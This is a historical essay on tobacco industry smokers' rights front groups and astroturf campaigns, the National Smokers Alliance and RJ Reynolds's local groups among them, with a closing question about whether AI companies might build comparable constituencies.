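# Smokers' Rights Groups, the Tobacco Industry's Accommodation Campaign, and Whether AI Has a Comparable Constituency

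## Why cigarette makers wanted other people to speak for them

Smokers' rights groups claim to speak for smokers against smoking restrictions and tobacco taxes. They appeared in the United States, Europe and Australia from the late 1970s onward, and in most documented cases cigarette companies paid for them. The companies also worked through trade associations of restaurants, bars and shops. The companies promoted "accommodation" as an alternative to smoking bans, under which smokers and nonsmokers would share premises through courtesy, separate sections and ventilation. Politicians who took up a smoking ban therefore tended to hear objections from smokers and restaurant owners much more than from cigarette makers.

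### From private risk to harm to others

As long as the only known victims of smoking were smokers, a company could defend it as a risk that adults chose for themselves. Evidence on secondhand smoke, which the industry called "environmental tobacco smoke", took away much of that defense, because the people harmed had not chosen to smoke. In a 2006 report, the U.S. Surgeon General dated official attention to the subject to 1972, when Jesse Steinfeld, who then held the office, raised it in a report to Congress. There was little data then, but in 1981 Hirayama in Japan and Trichopoulos in Greece each reported a higher risk of lung cancer among people married to smokers.

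By 1986 the Surgeon General had 13 epidemiological studies to consider. According to a summary by the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC), 11 of them found that lung cancer risk rose with exposure to other people's smoke, and six of those results were statistically significant. The other seven studies lacked a significant positive result, which left the companies' scientists room to dispute the evidence. But the Surgeon General's report also considered what doctors already knew about the toxicity of tobacco smoke at higher doses, and it concluded that involuntary smoking can cause lung cancer in nonsmokers.

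In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency classified secondhand smoke as a Group A carcinogen, meaning a substance known to cause cancer in humans. When the industry attacked the finding, the EPA answered that its Science Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, had addressed virtually every industry argument about lung cancer and unanimously endorsed the report's conclusions. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *Health Effects of Passive Smoking* credits the report with setting off a wave of local and state laws. That account, from a campaign group, slightly overstates the report's role, because Arizona had restricted smoking in public places as early as 1973 and Minnesota in 1975. Those early laws were weak, though. Over the following twenty years, people's idea of a reasonable law shifted from nonsmoking sections toward smoke-free laws, which ban smoking entirely in workplaces,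 restaurants, bars or other indoor places. Nonsmoking sections did not protect waiters from smoke that could give them cancer.

### What a smoking ban cost a cigarette company

Smoke-free laws leave people free to buy cigarettes but reduce sales indirectly, and the companies understood this well. People who cannot smoke at a desk or over lunch have fewer chances to smoke each day, and some find they can do without and quit. When nobody smokes in offices and restaurants, smoking also stops seeming normal, which leads more people to quit. Since the 1970s, people in the industry had considered the falling social acceptability of smoking their most serious problem.

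In 1993 a Philip Morris analyst called the likely financial impact of smoking bans "tremendous" and estimated that manufacturers would lose more than a billion dollars in profit every year if smokers cut three to five cigarettes a day. That reduction comes to about 55 to 90 packs a year per smoker, at 20 cigarettes to the pack. The profit figure is a forecast, so it is better evidence of what Philip Morris feared than of what bans did, although later research confirmed that smoke-free places do reduce cigarette consumption. In public, the companies warned that restaurants and shops would lose customers and did not mention their own sales.

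The industry faced the same problem in Europe. Philip Morris surveyed smokers and nonsmokers in ten European countries in 1989 and found that people there already widely believed secondhand smoke endangers health, and that annoyance was as high as in the United States.

SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry public relations strategies*, a wiki article that collects quotations from company papers, describes the industry as remarkably successful before the 1990s at stopping cigarette taxes and smoking bans in state legislatures. Health campaigners responded by turning to ballot measures, city councils and county boards. A lobbyist who is well connected in the state capital probably has less influence at a council hearing than a restaurant owner the council members know.

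### Why the companies did not want to argue in their own name

The industry worked out early that it would lose an argument about health. In 1978 it fought a California ballot measure that would have required separate smoking and nonsmoking sections, and the measure failed. The Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' joint lobbying organization, said in a presentation on the campaign that the battle "could not be waged successfully over the health issue" and that the best alternative ground was "government intrusion into our lives" (quoted by SourceWatch).

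Twelve years later, the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller told Philip Morris much the same thing. In a 1990 strategy paper, the firm wrote that the companies' continued denial that secondhand smoke was a health problem put them at odds with public opinion and left them "somewhat flat-footed". As long as the fight was about health, their opponents had the advantage.

When cigarette makers moved the fight to liberty, they needed to point to someone whose life the government was intruding on. A manufacturer was a poor candidate because it had an obvious financial motive, and by this time few people believed what it said about smoking anyway. A smoker who wanted a cigarette with his coffee was a much better one, and so was a bar owner who wanted to set the rules in her own bar. One of Philip Morris's plans had the company speaking at times as scientists, at times as the industry, and at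 times "as the smoker". The scientists could dispute the evidence, and the industry could talk about jobs and taxes. Complaints about freedom and fair treatment were more convincing from smokers, but speaking "as the smoker" meant that the company would supply the smoker's voice itself.

Not everyone in the industry thought this was wise. SourceWatch's *Burson-Marsteller and the National Smokers Alliance* reports that in 1990 Brennan Dawson of the Tobacco Institute asked, in a remark to *Congressional Quarterly*, whether people wouldn't see smokers' rights groups as "an arm of the tobacco industry" if the industry funded them and brought them to Washington. The worry was fair, because a smokers' group is useful to a cigarette company only while people see it as separate from the company. Funding extends the group's reach but puts its credibility at risk. The companies went ahead anyway, and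 in 1993 Philip Morris had Burson-Marsteller set up the largest of these groups, the National Smokers Alliance.

### Front groups, astroturf and real constituencies

A front group is an organization that appears independent but is secretly created, funded or directed by an outside interest. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, a 2023 guide to the industry's tactics, gives the example of smokers' rights groups, whose function is to build networks of ordinary people whom a company can quickly mobilize against smoking restrictions. The guide applies the label to any group that tobacco companies have created or funded, and adds that these groups usually hide or play down the connection. Concealment deserves more weight than the guide gives it, because a group that prints its sponsor's name on its letterhead may be biased but does not mislead its readers about who backs it.

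Astroturfing is a narrower tactic in which a company pays for a campaign and makes it look like a spontaneous movement of citizens. The name comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. The *Astroturfing* page of Tobacco Tactics, a University of Bath project that monitors the industry, describes it as a use of front groups in which individuals pretend to be voicing their own opinions on their own initiative.

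A constituency, by contrast, is a set of people or firms who share a stake in a policy and can be brought to act on it politically. Smokers plainly had a stake, since a ban meant standing outside in the rain to smoke. Whether they could be brought to act is a separate question, which a company can't settle by printing membership cards.

These categories overlap in practice, but a group that a company invents differs from a real group that takes a company's money. When Beverly Hills moved to ban smoking in restaurants in 1987, a public relations firm acting for the tobacco industry created the restaurant association that opposed the ban. Many state restaurant associations, however, had existed for years before they accepted tobacco money, with dues, officers and much business unrelated to smoking. Once its sponsor is known, an invented association may have nobody left to speak for, while a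 real one still has its members but faces the question of whether it would have taken the same position without the money. Some cases are mixed, since a company can invent an organization and then recruit people who sincerely share its position.

### What the internal documents can prove

Historians can sort these cases only because the companies lost control of their files. In 1994 an anonymous whistleblower copied a few thousand pages of confidential papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson and sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Glantz gave them to the UCSF Library. According to the library, Brown & Williamson sued to have them removed and lost, and the California Supreme Court turned down its appeal. Research on the papers began to appear in 1995. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest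 is essential to progress*, regard that as the point when health officials stopped treating the industry as a partner and began treating it as an opponent with its own interests.

The leak was small compared with what the courts released. Also in 1994, Mississippi and Minnesota each sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and Florida, Texas and other states filed similar suits over the next few years. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the companies to place millions of documents in public depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England. Later that year, 46 state attorneys general signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the major companies, which also had to publish their litigation documents on their own websites. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the leading companies had broken the racketeering law by misleading the public about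 the dangers of smoking, and the case extended their duty to disclose until 2021. The UCSF Library now hosts about 14 million tobacco industry documents and is still adding to its collections. Glantz's *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public* reported 4.9 million files from the vaping company Juul Labs by 2026.

The archive's strongest evidence is about what companies paid for and what they intended. According to the WHO, it includes invoices, copies of checks, organization charts, lists of consultants and political plans, along with letters and memos from executives, lawyers and public relations firms. A canceled check is very strong evidence that a company paid for a group, and a dated plan shows what the company hoped to get in return.

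The documentary record has gaps, some of them large. The companies withhold papers that they claim are legally privileged. They also have a history of destroying documents, which is why *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the industry's international coordinating bodies, calls its findings a conservative account. Firms that were not sued in the American cases left no comparable files. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* names Imperial, JTI and Swedish Match among them, and warns that missing documents may reflect a weak collection rather than a lack of activity. In the early years, even the available documents were hard to find. A search for "cigarette" in the index that Philip Morris supplied to the Minneapolis depository missed documents filed under more than 125 other terms, including "ciagerette" and "cicaret".

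*The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, which draws on the files of British American Tobacco, points out that ambition and office politics affect what managers write, and that one manager's paper may not reflect what the others thought. It still prefers such papers to interviews, in which executives can say whatever makes them look good. Caution is especially necessary with memos from public relations firms, which had good reason to tell a client that its smokers' group was thriving. The archive also overrepresents company-backed groups, because a smoker who wrote to the city council without help was unlikely to appear in Philip Morris's files.

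Influence is the hardest thing to establish. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* found extensive coordination inside the companies over what to tell a scientific committee, but concluded that the written record alone could not show that their efforts produced a particular outcome. Similarly, a memo can show that a company wanted a city council to weaken an ordinance and spent money on the effort, but the ordinance may have been weakened for some other reason.

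### Four questions for every campaign

Much of the writing on these campaigns stops once it has found the money. That is enough to expose a front group but not to tell whether a constituency stood behind it, which takes more questions:

1. Who paid for the campaign and directed it?
2. Did the members stand to lose something of their own?
3. Did they act without being paid or prompted?
4. Did the law change?

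Whether a company funded a group and whether it directed the group are separate questions. A company may pay dues to an association and have little say in what it does, or pay nothing and draft its letters. The members' stake should be judged by what they believed at the time. A restaurant owner who expected a smoke-free law to cut trade by a third had a sincere reason to object, even if that expectation came from a tobacco company's pamphlet and such laws turned out not to reduce restaurants' revenues.

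Unprompted action is probably the most telling of the four, and the easiest to fake. Signing a card in a bar takes almost no effort, while attending a council hearing takes an evening. Prompting alone does not make a campaign false, since unions and environmental groups regularly prompt their members. What people do after the phone calls and prepaid postcards stop is more revealing. A campaign can affect the law by delaying or weakening a measure as well as by defeating it, and the dates of votes and the outcomes in places without a campaign are often better evidence of that effect than the sponsor's own claims of victory.

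These questions also apply to other industries. Gilmore and colleagues argue that companies come into conflict with the public interest because they need to maximize sales and profit, whatever they sell, and cite growing evidence of the same political practices in industries such as alcohol, gambling and food. Governments are now weighing limits on frontier AI, which here means the most capable general-purpose models and the work of building stronger ones. Such limits would affect the people who use these models, the developers who build them and the businesses that depend on them. AI companies that oppose the limits could turn to these groups for support, and legislators will need to know whether the groups they hear from are speaking for themselves.

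## RJ Reynolds's local smokers' rights groups, 1987 to the mid-1990s

In the late 1980s, the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds tried to organize smokers across the United States in a project it called the "Partisan Movement". SourceWatch's *Building a Public Constituency* summarizes a 1987 strategy paper in which the company planned "to foster the largest, most vocal constituency of individuals in America". It wanted a smokers' rights group in every metropolitan area of more than 25,000 people, so that it could call on local smokers whenever a city council or legislature considered a smoking restriction or a cigarette tax.

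The planners expected to have 550 groups by the end of the year, with groups in 500 of the 750 areas on their list and another 50 groups in smaller places. They conceded that the groups varied in "age, size and quality". They proposed videos and leadership seminars, and wanted RJ Reynolds's public relations staff and the Tobacco Institute to coach spokespeople. They also hoped to recruit more members of minority groups, especially in city centers, where the company had made little progress.

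### How a group started

The Christian Science Monitor's *The Tobacco Industry's Smoke Screen*, a hostile opinion piece from August 1989, describes the first smokers' rights meeting in Springfield, Illinois. RJ Reynolds mailed invitations to people on lists it had built from cigarette rebate coupons and other promotions. It rented a room at a local hotel, sent the speakers, and provided soda, cookies, and free lighters, ashtrays and pens. It did not advertise the meeting, because it wanted to avoid a confrontation with local health groups. The speakers and a videotape presented smokers as a persecuted minority whose taxes and spending gave them economic clout. Nobody mentioned disease or the rights of nonsmokers. At the end, the company formed a Springfield smokers' rights group by asking the audience to sign up for another meeting the next month.

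RJ Reynolds was working to organize 239 of these meetings across the country. It had probably fallen well short of the 550 groups it had forecast for two years earlier, since it is hard to see why it would have needed so many introductory meetings if those groups already existed.

The coupon file gave RJ Reynolds a large head start over most political organizers, who have to find their supporters first, but a name on the list showed only that someone had wanted a discount on a carton of cigarettes.

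Once a group existed, RJ Reynolds supplied it with a toll-free hotline, a guide to fighting local ordinances, and a free newsletter with "action alerts" for particular states. The Tobacco Institute added a kit with talking points, draft letters and preprinted postcards to officials. A national clearinghouse, the Smokers' Rights Alliance, helped coordinate the groups. The Alliance said it was funded by membership dues and private donations, including some in-kind help from the Tobacco Institute. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the industry had created the Alliance, which also received substantial help from other tobacco sources.

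The Alliance soon took up a national issue, smoking on airplanes. In 1987 Congress had banned smoking on flights of two hours or less, and the ban was due to lapse in April 1990 unless Congress renewed it. The Alliance submitted a statement opposing renewal to a congressional hearing. Most passengers who smoked, however, supported the ban. Congress later extended it to almost all domestic flights.

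### The field coordinators and their members

RJ Reynolds ran the groups through paid field coordinators. Fallin, Grana and Glantz (2014), in *To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts*, found in the company's files that coordinators recruited members and held meetings. The coordinators also supplied meeting agendas, letters to newspapers and elected officials, petitions, and a script for calling politicians, which left members very little to write or plan themselves.

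Even so, many members did nothing. SourceWatch's *R.J. Reynolds Partisan Movement Weekly Activity Report* quotes a coordinator's report of November 28, 1990, on groups in the Southwest. One local leader was frustrated because his members only wanted to "gripe". Another had resigned as president, tired of "a bunch of old people who just wanted to sit around and get drunk". The coordinator could count on five people in the Flagstaff area. A fourth group drew 20 people to every monthly meeting, but none would take on any work.

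The coordinator also reported some successes. One group held a "Smokers Rights Ball" that raised $100, and another held a "Great American Smoke-In", a play on the American Cancer Society's annual quitting day. Two groups persuaded local hospitals, one of them a veterans' hospital, to bring back smoking rooms on the ground floor, and were pressing for rooms on every other floor.

The complaints are credible because they reflected badly on the coordinator who sent them in. The report also suggests that the members were real, with twenty people at every monthly meeting, a good turnout by the standards of many civic associations. They enjoyed each other's company and shared a grievance, and two groups got results when they wanted a room where they could smoke. Lobbying for a cigarette company's legislative program appealed to them much less.

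In 1993 a new firm, Ramhurst, started with RJ Reynolds's support. Two former coordinators of RJ Reynolds's smokers' groups, James Ellis and Doug Goodyear, ran it. Goodyear had also been a vice president of Walt Klein & Associates, a public relations firm that worked on the same program. By 1994 Ramhurst was coordinating the groups and supplying the field staff, while Walt Klein provided support services. This put another company between RJ Reynolds and the organizers, although RJ Reynolds still funded and owned the program. Tim Hyde, the company's director of national field operations, had proposed in 1990 to build a broader movement around freedom and choice. Several of the organizers later took that approach into political consulting.

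### What the newsletters told smokers

Cardador, Hazan and Glantz (1995), in *Tobacco industry smokers' rights publications*, analyzed 58 randomly selected issues from 1987 to 1992 and found that the number of tobacco company publications for smokers rose rapidly over the period. This is good evidence of how much the industry was printing but not of how many smokers were active, since a company can mail a free newsletter to people who never open it.

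According to Fallin and colleagues, the publications disputed the health effects of secondhand smoke and urged smokers to defend their freedom to choose. The industry had known since 1978 that it could not win over the general public on health. But these publications addressed smokers, and a smoker who worried about harming his family or coworkers probably needed reassurance before he would speak at a council meeting.

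Appeals about taxes could be blunter. In 1993, smokers' groups in Massachusetts sent a mailing that invoked the Boston Tea Party and warned that the federal cigarette tax might rise from 24 cents a pack to $1.24 or even $2.24.

### The groups against local ordinances

The companies needed local people most before city councils, where their own lobbyists had little influence. A secret poll for the Tobacco Institute in 1982 found that open industry opposition made voters more likely to support a smoking restriction. The Institute's West Coast lobbyist, Ron Saldana, attended council hearings but rarely testified, because he lost all credibility once people knew who employed him. By 1990, 213 California communities had passed indoor smoking ordinances (Glantz and Balbach, *Tobacco War*, 2000).

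RJ Reynolds had a chance to test its approach in Lodi, a farming town of about 50,000 people in California's Central Valley. On May 16, 1990, the city council voted 4–1 to ban smoking in almost all indoor public places, with exceptions for bars and a few other premises. Hardly anyone at the meeting objected. The council had to vote again before the ordinance became law, and in the three weeks between the votes RJ Reynolds sent residents an "Action Alert" letter. The letter listed the council members' telephone numbers, asked people to attend the next meeting, and gave a toll-free company number for questions.

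About 400 people came on June 6, and some hissed and booed the ordinance's supporters. Everyone who spoke against the ordinance lived in Lodi. Opponents handed the council petitions with more than 3,000 signatures. The council passed the ordinance 4–1, the same margin as before.

A new local group, Taxpayers United for Freedom (TUFF), then tried to overturn the ordinance in a referendum. It needed 2,369 signatures and collected 5,051. Its spokesman said the tobacco companies had given it only ashtrays and lighters, which was untrue. The firm of an RJ Reynolds consultant lent TUFF $1,200. The main speaker at one of its big fundraisers was Rudy Cole, the political consultant the Tobacco Institute had hired to create the restaurant association in Beverly Hills. RJ Reynolds also paid for its own letters urging Lodi residents to vote against the ordinance.

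Still, TUFF had real local support. It collected more than $11,439 from residents, local businesses and fundraising events, mostly in gifts of less than $100. The ordinance's supporters raised $12,025, much of it from doctors. In November, 60 percent of voters upheld the ordinance, a share Glantz and Balbach call overwhelming. TUFF then threatened to recall the council members who had voted for the ordinance, challenged the law in court, and tried to organize people to disobey it, all without success. Lodi's smokers and their friends were plainly angry on their own account, whatever RJ Reynolds did to stir them up, but the ban's supporters outnumbered them.

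The vote also shows that the council would have misjudged opinion in Lodi if it had relied on the petition. Glantz and Balbach report 1,986 votes for the ordinance and 1,470 against, or 57 percent in favor. By those totals, more than three people signed the petition for each one who voted against the ordinance. The totals look low for a November election in a town of that size and may be incomplete, so the ratio is uncertain.

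Sources disagree somewhat about how far one can generalize from Lodi. Samuels and Glantz (1991), in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, compared several recent California campaigns and concluded that the health groups won whenever they committed serious time and resources. When they did not, the industry won, more by default than because it had more money. Glantz and Samuel (1991), in *Tobacco Control Activities and the Tobacco Industry's Response in California Communities*, made the stronger claim that such a commitment always defeats the industry.

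"Always" is too strong. After a defeat, people can easily decide that the losing side was not serious enough, and Glantz himself campaigned in many of these fights. California also had an unusually experienced nonsmokers' movement. And some councils may have dropped the idea of an ordinance because they expected a room full of angry smokers, leaving no vote to study. The Monitor's critic, who had no sympathy for the groups, conceded that they had stirred up resistance to local health measures in a few places.

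Fallin and colleagues nonetheless judge that the smokers' groups were ineffective at protecting the industry's interests, particularly against local smoke-free laws. The companies phased the groups out in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

### The Clinton health plan

The smokers' rights groups had a better chance of finding allies when they opposed cigarette taxes. One RJ Reynolds field coordinator recalled that the program shifted its emphasis to building coalitions in about its third year, and that anti-tax groups were "a natural". Those groups objected to any tax, so nobody had to defend smoking to them.

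President Clinton's health care plan of 1993 and 1994 was the largest test of this idea. The plan would have covered nearly everyone in the country, funded partly by an extra 75 cents of tax on each pack of cigarettes, or about $270 a year for someone who smoked a pack a day. A 1994 brochure, *Why President Clinton's Cigarette Tax Plan Is Unfair to America's Smokers*, told smokers to write to Congress and newspapers, and to call and visit lawmakers. It also gave them arguments to use, such as that the tax would hurt the economy and that government had no business in health care.

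RJ Reynolds's smokers' groups, coordinated by Ramhurst, joined a broad coalition against the health plan. The coalition included Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market organization that David Koch of Koch Industries had helped to found. It organized community events and protests at town hall meetings. An apparent report to the head of Philip Morris describes a $400,000 gift to the organization for a grassroots program aimed at undecided Democrats on an important House committee. According to the document, Philip Morris was also working "behind the scenes" against the plan as a whole.

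The plan died in September 1994 without a floor vote in either chamber. *Our reach is wide by any corporate standard* (Tesler and Malone, 2010) argues that the tobacco companies helped defeat it by mobilizing groups from across the political spectrum. *Impact of tobacco industry and other corporations in the defeat* (Givel, 2017), which checked the companies' files against Clinton White House papers, disagrees. By July 1994 the industry had accepted a compromise of 45 cents a pack, phased in over five years. Givel concludes from this that the industry and its allies had no role in the final defeat, and blames opposition from other businesses, competing bills and a lack of time.

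Givel is probably right about the last weeks, because health insurers and small businesses had much more at stake in the plan than cigarette makers did once the tax had shrunk. But "no role" goes too far, because the industry attacked the plan for months before it accepted the compromise. In a document that Givel quotes, Philip Morris claimed that "intense grassroots efforts" aimed at wavering Democrats deadlocked key committees and forced Congress to retreat. The company was praising its own work, so the claim needs some discounting, but the industry's attacks in the spring could still have damaged the plan before it settled in July.

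The industry's clearest success was in reducing the size of the tax increase. The administration had earlier considered an increase of $2 a pack, and two Senate committees had backed $1. Another Philip Morris document attributes the drop to 45 cents to Democrats from tobacco-growing states, whose votes the party's leaders needed. Those members represented tobacco farmers and would have fought the tax even without postcards from smokers. This record doesn't show how much the smokers' groups added.

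RJ Reynolds did not think it had built a lasting alliance. In November 1994 it expected the administration to return with a more modest plan, perhaps one that did not require employers to pay for insurance. If that happened, the company expected to lose many of its 1994 allies, who had opposed the first plan for reasons unrelated to cigarettes.

The organizers were still using the same method in the states in 1996, when a Ramhurst representative recruited people to write newspaper opinion pieces against a New Jersey cigarette tax increase. The recruits included the president of the state's smokers' rights group, the head of the New Jersey branch of Citizens for a Sound Economy, and the antitax campaigner Grover Norquist.

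### State laws that protect smokers at work

Smokers did win new legal rights in hiring during this period. Some employers had begun refusing to hire anyone who smoked, even at home. *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?* (Patel and Schmidt, 2017) found that 29 states and the District of Columbia had laws protecting smokers against this in at least some jobs. States passed nearly all of these laws between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, while smokers' groups were losing to city councils.

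The difference makes sense because the case for smoke-free laws depended on harm to other people, and smoking at home does not expose colleagues to smoke. An employer who turned someone away for it was intruding on private life, just as the industry had always accused government of doing.

This argument also attracted a well-known ally, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which lobbied before many of the laws passed and presented smoking as a private matter. Lewis Maltby, who led the ACLU's work on the issue, wrote that Philip Morris had given the national office $75,000 a year for three years from 1988 for a new program on workplace civil liberties, and that the ACLU had worked closely with the company's public affairs staff on particular bills. The Texas Observer (1993), citing the Advocacy Institute, put Philip Morris's gifts to the ACLU at $500,000 between 1987 and 1992, and reported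 further sums from RJ Reynolds's parent company and the Tobacco Institute. The sponsor of New Hampshire's bill said that a Philip Morris lobbyist, a former speaker of the state House, had brought it to him.

The ACLU would probably have taken the same side without the money, since civil liberties groups ordinarily object to employers controlling what people do at home. Eight states wrote their laws to cover lawful products or lawful activities in general, which was far more than a cigarette company needed. The grants most likely paid for more lobbying for a position the ACLU already held, but they also gave it a reason not to examine its partner closely.

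The Tobacco Institute also tried to convince employers that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protected smokers. Its 1992 plan set aside $200,000 for a lawyer's seminars, writing and media tours, according to *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'*. Smokers might well qualify as disabled if they were addicted, but the industry did not want to admit that they were. The Institute therefore argued that employers merely perceived smokers as disabled. Patel and Schmidt report that courts do not appear to have accepted that the act covers smokers.

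The state laws protected smokers, who were more likely than other Americans to be unemployed. Patel and Schmidt cite figures showing that about 45 percent of unemployed Americans smoked, compared with 28 percent of those with full-time jobs. They defend the laws on these grounds, despite their doubts about some of the people who lobbied for them. However, only seven states protected every employee. Others made exceptions for police officers and firefighters, for jobs in which not smoking was a genuine requirement, or for nonprofit organizations such as cancer charities.

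The laws also did not prevent smoking bans. Kentucky, a leading tobacco-growing state, protected smokers in the same employment discrimination law that covered race, religion and sex, but only if they complied with their employer's smoking policy. An employer there could not refuse to hire someone for smoking at home, but it could still ban smoking throughout the building.

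## Philip Morris and the National Smokers Alliance, 1993 to 1999

While RJ Reynolds organized smokers town by town, its larger rival Philip Morris funded a single national organization, the National Smokers Alliance. The Alliance started in 1993 and was based in Virginia. By the end of 1998, it claimed more than 3 million members, or about one in 17 American smokers.

### How Philip Morris set it up

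In a draft plan of July 1993, Philip Morris wrote that even members of Congress from tobacco states were "losing heart for defending smokers' rights", and that the industry had not yet used its full power on smokers' behalf. Fallin and colleagues, who cite the plan, report that Philip Morris came up with the idea for the National Smokers Alliance, provided almost all of its funding and presented it as independent. The public relations firm Burson-Marsteller planned the organization and used its own grassroots lobbying unit to sign up the first members.

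The alliance's leaders came from the same firm. Thomas Humber, the president, had handled the Philip Morris account there as a senior vice president, and before that had directed government affairs for Brown & Williamson. Gary Auxier, the vice president, had also worked on the account. In 1992 he had proposed "The New Boston Tea Party", a campaign against tobacco and other excise taxes, in which citizens would carry signs and petitions and perhaps wear costumes.

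The alliance's board for 1994–95 consisted of Humber and four others: a former co-chair of the Republican National Committee, a former Treasury official, a former lobbyist and the head of a Virginia broadcasting company. The alliance also had a longer list of advisers from both parties, including Pierre Salinger, a former White House press secretary who was by then a Burson-Marsteller executive. These people knew how to reach politicians, but there is little sign that ordinary smokers had any part in running the organization.

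An outline from March 1994, which appears in SourceWatch's *Additional Items for Discussion*, shows some of what Burson-Marsteller hoped to do with the members. The firm suggested a campaign against Taco Bell, a restaurant chain that had chosen to go smoke-free, and a political action committee to defeat selected members of Congress. It also suggested a fund through which smokers would help pay for lawsuits, which would have had them paying legal bills for one of the richest companies in the country. These were only suggestions, and some may never have been pursued.

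Philip Morris also had a conflict of interest with the smokers it recruited, because polls found that about 70 percent of adult smokers wished they could quit. The alliance promised to "empower" smokers, a word that alarmed some in the industry. *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"*, by Rampton and Stauber, quotes an industry strategy document: "We don't want to 'empower' them to the point that they'll quit." An independent smokers' organization might well have offered its members help with quitting.

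### Recruiting in bars and bowling alleys

RJ Reynolds had invited smokers to meetings, but the alliance sent recruiters to places where people already smoked. Stauber's *National Smokers Alliance* (1994), a hostile article that draws on the group's newsletter, reported that the alliance was paying hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed college students, to sign up members in bars and bowling alleys in Washington, Atlanta, Chicago, New York and other cities. Eric Schippers, who ran the drive, said that 180 recruiters in Chicago had enrolled more than 40,000 people in the first two months, and that national membership had passed 300,000 by mid-1994.

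The Chicago figure comes to about 220 sign-ups per recruiter, or around five per working day, which is plausible in a bar full of smokers. Burson-Marsteller also tried recruiting outside office buildings, where workplace bans had sent smokers, and reported 6,800 new members from a small test.

Other people joined by telephone. The alliance bought full-page newspaper advertisements with a toll-free number, and every caller got three months of the newsletter free, ten cards for signing up friends, and stickers reading "I am a smoker and have spent $____ in your establishment" to leave in shops and restaurants. The stickers let smokers put pressure on owners without arguing about health, and they reached owners who might have banned smoking voluntarily. A member who recruited ten more people at $10 each could win a T-shirt.

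The alliance then told its recruits whom to write to. It sent a first-class mailing to hundreds of thousands of smokers, urging them to oppose federal rules that would have restricted smoking at work. Members could also call a toll-free number to learn which politicians or officials to send letters to that week.

### What three million members paid

The alliance took in $42 million between 1993 and 1996, according to tax filings described in the Los Angeles Times' *Behind Fuming Bar Owners Is Savvy, Well-Heeled Group* (1998). It paid more than $4.4 million of this to Burson-Marsteller, one of its public relations firms, and in 1996 it paid Humber a salary of $450,000. The law did not require the alliance to publish what each donor gave, and it chose not to, but Auxier told the newspaper that Philip Morris, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard were contributors.

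Even without a breakdown, dues cannot have amounted to much. If all 300,000 members of mid-1994 had paid $10 once, dues would have brought in $3 million, or about 7 percent of the four-year total. If the 3 million members the alliance later claimed had done the same, the total would have been $30 million. That is very hard to reconcile with Philip Morris having paid for almost everything, so most members probably never paid.

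Dues give members some control, because an organization that depends on them has to find out what its members want or lose income when they leave. The alliance could have lost a million members with almost no effect on its income, as long as Philip Morris was satisfied, so being a member meant little more than being on its mailing list.

A mailing list of that size is still worth paying for if a company wants letters sent to Congress, but the membership figure didn't show how many people would write them. The alliance's work in California gives a better idea of that.

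### California's smoke-free bars

In 1994 California passed a law making almost all indoor workplaces smoke-free from January 1995. Bars and gaming rooms got two more years, in case a federal or state agency set a safe level of exposure to smoke in the meantime. Glantz and Balbach recall that Glantz himself had opposed the law because he doubted the legislature would stand up to the industry and pass a strong one. In November 1994, Philip Morris sponsored a ballot measure that would have replaced the law and the stricter local ordinances with weaker statewide rules. Voters rejected it, with 71 percent against.

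No agency set a safe level. According to *Turning the Tide* (Magzamen and Glantz, 1999), neither the bars nor the tobacco industry asked the state's workplace safety board for one in those two years. But in 1996, a legislator introduced a bill to give the board three more years. The alliance put up posters in more than 2,000 bars to support the delay and handed out "action coasters" for customers and owners to send to legislators. A Senate committee cut the extension to one year, and Governor Pete Wilson signed it.

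The alliance and the companies then stopped sponsoring such bills, and California bar and tavern associations became the main organizations asking for delay or repeal. But Philip Morris remained involved. In 1997 Joe Lang, a lobbyist for Philip Morris and for a casino and racetrack, drafted a provision for a further delay. A legislator inserted it into a horse racing bill that had already passed the Senate, so that the Senate would have less chance to block it. The Assembly approved it 44–28. Bill Lockyer, who led the Senate, had taken $177,850 from the industry over the years but now opposed more delay. He sent the bill to a committee, which killed it by putting off the vote.

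Smoking in bars became illegal on January 1, 1998, and the alliance's campaign grew much larger. Its new coasters carried the slogan "I'm a constituent, not a criminal" and had spaces for a customer's name and address. Bar owners got an envelope for mailing the coasters to elected officials. The alliance also arranged meetings between bar owners and lawmakers. Burson-Marsteller sent a press release about every three days. On January 26, Philip Morris wrote to its customers, enclosing preprinted postcards and postage-paid envelopes.

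When 200 bar owners met at a Sacramento tavern that week, some of the petitions and placards came from the alliance. Jim Keenan, a bar owner who helped organize the meeting, had been getting advice from a Burson-Marsteller specialist on which lawmakers to call.

On January 28 the Assembly voted 42–26 to allow smoking in bars again until at least 2001. Philip Morris's postcards can hardly have affected the vote, because the company's letter was dated only two days earlier. The bar owners' complaints and the month of news coverage may have influenced it, as may tobacco industry money. Members who voted for the bill received an average of $9,829 from the industry in 1997 and 1998, compared with $38 for those who voted against it. The gap does not prove that contributions bought votes, because companies also give to politicians who already agree with them. Still, the Assembly had backed almost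 the same proposal the year before, when bars had not yet lost any customers because of the law.

The repeal bill then went to the Senate, whose new leader, John Burton, had a strong record on public health. The Senate's Rules Committee, which Burton controlled, sent it to a health committee chaired by Diane Watson, one of the legislature's firmest supporters of tobacco control. At the hearing in March, Watson reminded the bill's supporters how Californians had voted in 1994, and the bill died in committee. In June another attempt failed on an 8–8 vote in an Assembly committee, with 20 to 25 tobacco lobbyists in the room. The last of nine bills to delay or repeal the bar law lost 3–6 in April 1999.

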